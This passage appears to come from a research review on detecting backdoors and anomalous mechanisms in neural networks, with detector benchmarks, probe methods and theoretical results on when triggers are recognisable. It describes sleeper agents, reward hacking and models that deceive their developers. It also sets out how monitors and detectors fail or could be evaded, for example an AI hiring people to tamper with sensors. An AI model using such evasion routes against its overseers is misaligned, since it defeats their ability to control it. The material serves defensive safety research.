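An earlier update on the same project by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compares the two kinds of detector in more detail. It distinguishes an online setting, where the detector has only the trusted data and must judge each new input as it arrives, from an offline setting, where it can first study a batch of unlabeled new inputs. The offline setting is easier if the same anomaly occurs many times, because the anomalous cases then form a group. On Mistral, the best average AUROC was 0.87 online and 0.94 offline, both with activation-based detectors.

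These averages combine near-perfect scores with failures. On the task about whether one sentence implies another, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.57 with activations and 0.91 with attribution. On city populations, it scored 1.00 with activations and 0.93 with attribution. Averaging the activation and attribution scores gave 0.84 across all tasks, slightly below activations alone.

Detectors based on activations mostly succeed and fail together. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across tasks and layers and found that the results of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a detector based on sparse autoencoder features. Combining several of these detectors would therefore add little. The correlation between activation and attribution detectors was only 0.60, so there may be a better way to combine those two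 types.

EleutherAI also looked for the part of the network that switches between the two ways of answering by swapping activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the name. For several tasks, one connection between the last two layers seemed to play a large role in the switch. This supports the idea that the two behaviors have different mechanisms, but the search required known examples of the anomalous behavior, which a detector wouldn't have.

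The Mahalanobis detector may be unreliable against deliberate attacks. In a small experiment, EleutherAI used it to find adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. It reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images, even though nobody tried to fool the detector itself.

### Probes for known kinds of misbehavior

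If developers know what kind of misbehavior to look for, they can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect signs of it in the activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to detect the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had trained. Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea by training a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.64 on Mistral, much worse than the original probes had done on sleeper agents. Perhaps a model that follows a bad rule of thumb doesn't represent its answer as a misconception, while training a model to deceive leaves more signs that a probe can detect.

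Probes have since moved into practical use. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind use them to catch people who misuse a model. Anthropic monitors for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and Google DeepMind monitors for help with cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1 percent of the time against every method tested. Neither system addresses misbehavior that starts with the model itself.

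Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in the activations that accompanies reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. But each probe is trained to detect a particular behavior, so a probe for reward hacking might miss a backdoor that produces insecure code. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch misbehavior that nobody anticipated.

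Another option is to translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. If the reconstruction is good, the text must have carried much of the information in the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand.

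Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team is concerned that a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less and less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

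### A thousand false alarms for each true one

The rarity of the behavior makes any detector's alarms hard to use. Suppose that a network misbehaves on one input in a million, and that a detector catches every case but also flags 0.1 percent of normal inputs. A million inputs will produce about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all will take about 83 hours. For a model that answers a billion queries, the same detector would produce about a million false alarms, which would take about 83,000 hours to check.

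If r is the rate of the behavior, h the share of cases the detector catches and a its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

rh / (rh + (1 − r)a).

If r is one in a million, even a detector that misses nothing must have a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for half of its alarms to be true.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee anything like this. A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, and a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more anomalous inputs. The table gives a rough estimate of the share of anomalous inputs a detector would catch if the scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed two bell curves of the same width.

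| AUROC | Caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Caught at one false alarm in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 7% | 0.08% |
| 0.94 | 19% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 35% |

The two middling scores are EleutherAI's best averages, online and offline. The table is only an illustration, because real scores need not follow bell curves and the separation on arithmetic was close to perfect. But it suggests that a detector could do well in an experiment with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs and still be of little use against a one-in-a-million trigger.

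The rarity of the trigger also affects how much testing the detector needs. By the 3/n rule, showing that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million takes about three million normal inputs without an alarm. Ordinary testing needs as many inputs to set the same limit on the rate of a bad behavior, but the inputs used to test the detector don't have to contain the trigger, so the result can be useful even if only an attacker knows the trigger.

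A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If a slower detector examines every input the first one flags and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms, the 1,000 false alarms fall to 10. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. That seems unlikely for two methods based on activations, given how closely their results agree.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on what the detector is used for. Johnston and colleagues consider a developer who uses one to filter training examples. Discarding one normal example in 1,000 does almost no harm, so even a mediocre detector might be worth having. They conclude that the methods may work for low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones.

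### Harmless novelties and usual reasons

This arithmetic assumes that false alarms are scattered at random over normal inputs, but they may be concentrated on whatever is new. David Matolcsi, who spent a little over a year at ARC as a theoretical researcher and became skeptical of its agenda, raises this objection in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In his example, a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI guarding the diamond defeats them with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in place, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "usual" could include this defense and still exclude tampering with the cameras. He suspects that even a thief with a slightly different drill might set off a false alarm.

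Christiano anticipated this problem in his essay. If the diamond is safe in the trusted data because nobody tries to rob the vault, a clever defense against a real thief would look as abnormal as a hacked camera. One of ARC's answers is that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still achieve things that no human could. Another is that if the main worry is a model that deceives its developers, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. This second answer again requires people to check alarms, which is a lot of work if unfamiliar situations are common.

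ARC's most important answer is to use more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate as well as in front of a camera. When the AI fights off a thief, the camera and the plate both look normal for the same reason, which is that the diamond is still there. When a thief tampers with both sensors, each looks normal for a separate reason, and they agree only because the thief arranged it. A detector could therefore look for the point where the causal histories of the two readings meet and accept any route that passes through it, which would allow the AI's defense but not the tampering.

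Matolcsi describes a later version of the idea, which tests what would happen if the AI had carried out only some of its actions. If it carried out half of an honest defense, the diamond might be lost, but the sensors would still agree. If it carried out half of a cover-up, one camera might show the diamond while another showed an empty vault. Matolcsi finds this clever but points out that it fails if the thief is also tampering with the cameras. An honest AI that protects all the cameras would then look guilty, because half of its actions would protect only half of them. ARC has acknowledged this weakness. An AI could also escape the test by hiring people to do the tampering, because leaving out part of the hiring might not make the sensors disagree.

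Matolcsi's other objection concerns a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well only while that serves them. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as a hope of catching the moment when such a model turns on its developers. But the model might help its developers during training and later betray them for the same reason, to get closer to power. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, so even the betrayal might not be entirely new.

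Christiano's reply to the first part is that the detector should explain variation. On the trusted data, the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary only because its beliefs about the world do. When it starts to lie, its answers vary for a new reason, even if the same parts of the network are involved and the ultimate goal hasn't changed. In the earlier example's terms, the decision to lie is a v that was always 0. This seems a good answer if the model was perfectly honest on the trusted data, but a weaker one if it sometimes lied, because the detector would have learned to treat those lies as normal variation. The choice of ε is meant to deal with this, but it works only if the developer correctly judges how rare the lies were.

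These disputes are hard to settle while nobody has a working method. ARC has also studied an easier problem, in which a slow but trusted model defines the right answer and the detector has to predict when a fast, untrusted model would disagree with it. This version at least defines an anomaly clearly. But Matolcsi compares the task to explaining why a strong chess program usually agrees with an exhaustive search of every possible game, and sees no way to match the steps of one to the steps of the other.

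*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent personal account from inside ARC, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the organization's plan. It reports that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Many researchers at ARC remain optimistic about it, but they have mostly set it aside while they work on explaining why networks perform well.

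## When a trigger can be recognized in principle

Mechanistic anomaly detection still lacks a precise definition, but a simpler version of the problem has one. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask when one can tell, from a function and a single input, whether that input is a trigger. They ask about inputs because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown in 2022 that someone can plant a backdoor that no feasible computation can find from the model alone.

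### An attacker, a defender and one input

Christiano and colleagues define the problem as a game about functions that turn a string of n bits into a 0 or a 1. All the functions come from a class F that both players know. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D of inputs.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
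4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on additional random inputs from D, but never sees the other function. If no f* satisfies the third step, the defender wins whenever the coin selects the backdoor. Guessing wins half the time, and a class is "ε-defendable" with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

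### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose that every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input, and that inputs are 20 bits long, so there are about a million of them. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. These two functions differ on only two inputs. A defender who receives f* and x* sees a function that outputs 1 on one random input, and a different input on which it outputs 0. A defender who receives f and a random input almost always sees the same thing, so the defender can do little better than guess which pair they received.

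In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f before x* is drawn at random, so x* is almost certainly not the code for f. The attacker can then change the output at x* only by choosing the lock that opens with x*. The defender can therefore say "backdoor" whenever the input opens the lock, and will be wrong about once in a million games. Without the random draw, the defender could not tell whether the attacker had added a special case or removed one.

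### VC dimension and the rarity of the change

A defender's success depends mainly on how flexible the class is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The locks have a VC dimension of 1, because no lock opens with two codes.

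Threshold functions also have a VC dimension of 1. Each takes a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and outputs 1 if it is at least t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that t is 500, all inputs are equally likely and ε is 1 percent. To change the output at 700, the attacker would have to raise the threshold above 700, which would also change the output for every number from 500 to 699. Because ε allows at most ten changes, the attacker can use only the 20 triggers from 490 to 509. A defender who always says "no backdoor" therefore loses only 1 percent of games.

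The class of all tables with 1,000 entries is much more flexible and has a VC dimension of 1,000. The attacker can change any single entry without changing the other 999. If the original table was random, the altered one looks just as random, so the defender can only guess.

For any class, Christiano and colleagues prove that some defender wins with probability at least

max(½, 1 − 15dε),

and that no defender can guarantee more than

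max(½, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε).

For d = 1,000 this gives:

| Largest share of inputs changed (ε) | Guaranteed to some defender | Upper limit for any defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |

An attacker's change to a network is easier to recognize when it affects a smaller share of the inputs, because a class of functions with limited flexibility contains few that can confine the change so narrowly. A rarer intermittent fault, by contrast, takes more readings to find.

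ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* estimates that a neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of weights. For a network with 7 billion weights, the formula guarantees that a trigger can be recognized with 99 percent confidence only if the change affects fewer than about one input in 10 trillion. But such bounds are known to be weak for networks, which usually learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, so defense may be possible for much more common triggers.

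### Learning a clean copy and comparing

The proof of the guarantee gives a method for recognizing a trigger. Since f and f* agree almost everywhere, a random sample of outputs from f* consists almost entirely of correct outputs of f. The defender uses such a sample to learn to predict f, and flags the input in question as a trigger if the output of f* differs from the prediction.

An older result by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth shows that m − 1 examples are enough to predict the output for a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m. This bound applies to the trigger because the trigger is random and the attacker chose f without knowing it. An attacker who could pick the trigger might pick an input that the method usually gets wrong.

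A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is more likely to include an input that the attacker changed. The defender therefore sets the sample size m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including a changed input below 1 in 5. The defender then repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote. With enough repetitions, the samples that include a changed input are very unlikely to decide the vote.

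Christiano and colleagues also give a method that picks a random function from the class, strongly favoring those close to the suspect function, and compares the two on the given input. Its guarantee is only slightly weaker than that of the method that learns a new function from examples. They think the random method may be more practical for real networks, because the defender could make small random changes to the existing weights instead of training new models.

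### Compared with repeated testing

A defender learning a copy of a network and a technician repeatedly testing a device both observe many ordinary runs in which nothing goes wrong. The technician uses correct readings to clear a suspect component, while the defender uses correct outputs to infer what the output should be on another input. The learned copy serves as the system description that networks lack, and a disagreement between the network's output and the copy's is like the wrong carry in the full adder.

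The number of runs therefore depends mostly on the class, not on how rare the trigger is. If d is 1,000 and the trigger appears in one input in a trillion, a single copy learned from 100,000 examples would misjudge the given input at most about 1 percent of the time. Ordinary testing would take about 4.6 trillion clean runs to make such a backdoor 100 times less probable, though it can begin before anyone has a suspicious input.

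The game also avoids the problem of false alarms by making triggers as common as ordinary inputs. The voting method may flag a fraction of up to 10dε of ordinary inputs, so with d = 1,000 it could raise 10,000 false alarms for every trigger that appears by chance.

### When computing time is limited

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method takes time exponential in n, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders that run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time program can use random examples to produce an approximately correct copy of any function in it, with high probability and for any distribution of inputs. The defender can use that program to learn the copies, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided that ε is small enough.

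The converse is false, because a class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if it can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a class of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker can't find a backdoored function f* close to the original function f, so the defender wins by always saying "no backdoor". The functions can't be learned efficiently because the output on one input gives no information about the output on another. The example is artificial, since the functions need access to an enormous number of random bits.

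Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k checks to reach receives one input in 2ᵏ. The defender flags an input as a trigger if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the altered tree. Every input that matches x* on the bits checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of these inputs. These make up at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs, but the trees disagree on at most a fraction ε, so a and b can't both be small when ε is small.

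For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, the defender could reject any input that reaches depth 17 or more. A random input goes that deep less than 1 percent of the time. If ε is one in 10 billion, a + b must be at least 34. A trigger that reaches depth 16 or less in the original tree must then reach at least depth 18 in the altered one, so the defender will reject it.

This takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from uniformly random examples. Efficient methods exist if the learner can choose the inputs, as the defender can here, but they require running the tree many more times.

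The depth check is a simple way to judge an output by how the function produced it, but similar checks can fail for other functions. In an example found by Thomas Read, the original formula outputs 1 when the last two of n bits are both 1, and the backdoored formula differs only when every bit except the last is 1. With 30 bits, the two formulas differ on about one input in a billion. Yet the attacker can write the backdoored formula so that every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A monitor that looked for unusual combinations at individual gates would then find nothing, although rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the rare case.

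Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

### From constructed functions to trained networks

Boolean circuits can express essentially anything that neural networks can, so no efficient method can recognize triggers in every possible network. But the proof concerns functions that an attacker has carefully built to hide a change. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a function. It finds it much more plausible that the workings of trained networks are obscured in a looser sense, since people already struggle to understand them.

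Whether a trigger can be recognized also depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* argues that if the labels on the attacker's poisoned training examples are enough to teach the model a rule for recognizing triggers, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. In one experiment, the trigger was a sequence of 16 numbers, and the secret rule depended on only one of them. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than chance. However, the defender needs examples already labeled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor who has never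 seen the trigger may not have.

Another experiment examined whether a model that learns from a backdoored model also acquires the backdoor. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained "teacher" models to refuse almost every request that contained a trigger, then trained "student" models to imitate them. Students that learned from the teachers' written outputs refused 1.7 percent of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2 percent for the original models before any such training. Students that learned to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token refused 20 percent on average, and 85.5 percent in the worst case, where the trigger consisted of common words.

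These results support learning from outputs alone, as in the proof. Mansurov and colleagues did not use the students as detectors. That would be harder than in the game, because two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. Activation-matched finetuning, a practical relative of the method, avoids this problem by comparing activations. But activations may carry even more information than output probabilities, so a reference model trained to match them might also pick up part of the backdoor.

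A defender may not need to decide whether an input is a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, studies ways to remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. According to Christiano and colleagues, it gives efficient methods for correcting individual outputs of functions that are close to linear or polynomial. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, covers attacks that don't involve backdoors. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some tasks with many valid answers, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that would defeat any model fixed in advance.

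The assumption that the trigger is random is the hardest to carry over to real networks. Someone who plants a backdoor usually chooses the trigger, so the guarantee doesn't cover a phrase such as the DEPLOYMENT trigger, even if comparing the model with a copy happens to work. ARC is most concerned about a model that behaves well only while its inputs suggest that it is in training. The trigger for its bad behavior then depends on the model's own reasoning, and a similarly trained copy might develop the same behavior.

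ARC therefore suggests versions of the game that restrict the attacker differently or give the defender a record of how the attacker built the function. Even the backdoors in the impossibility proof would be easy to detect for a defender who had the secret information used to build them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* likewise proposes monitoring training and recording new structure as it forms in the weights, because analyzing the finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case.
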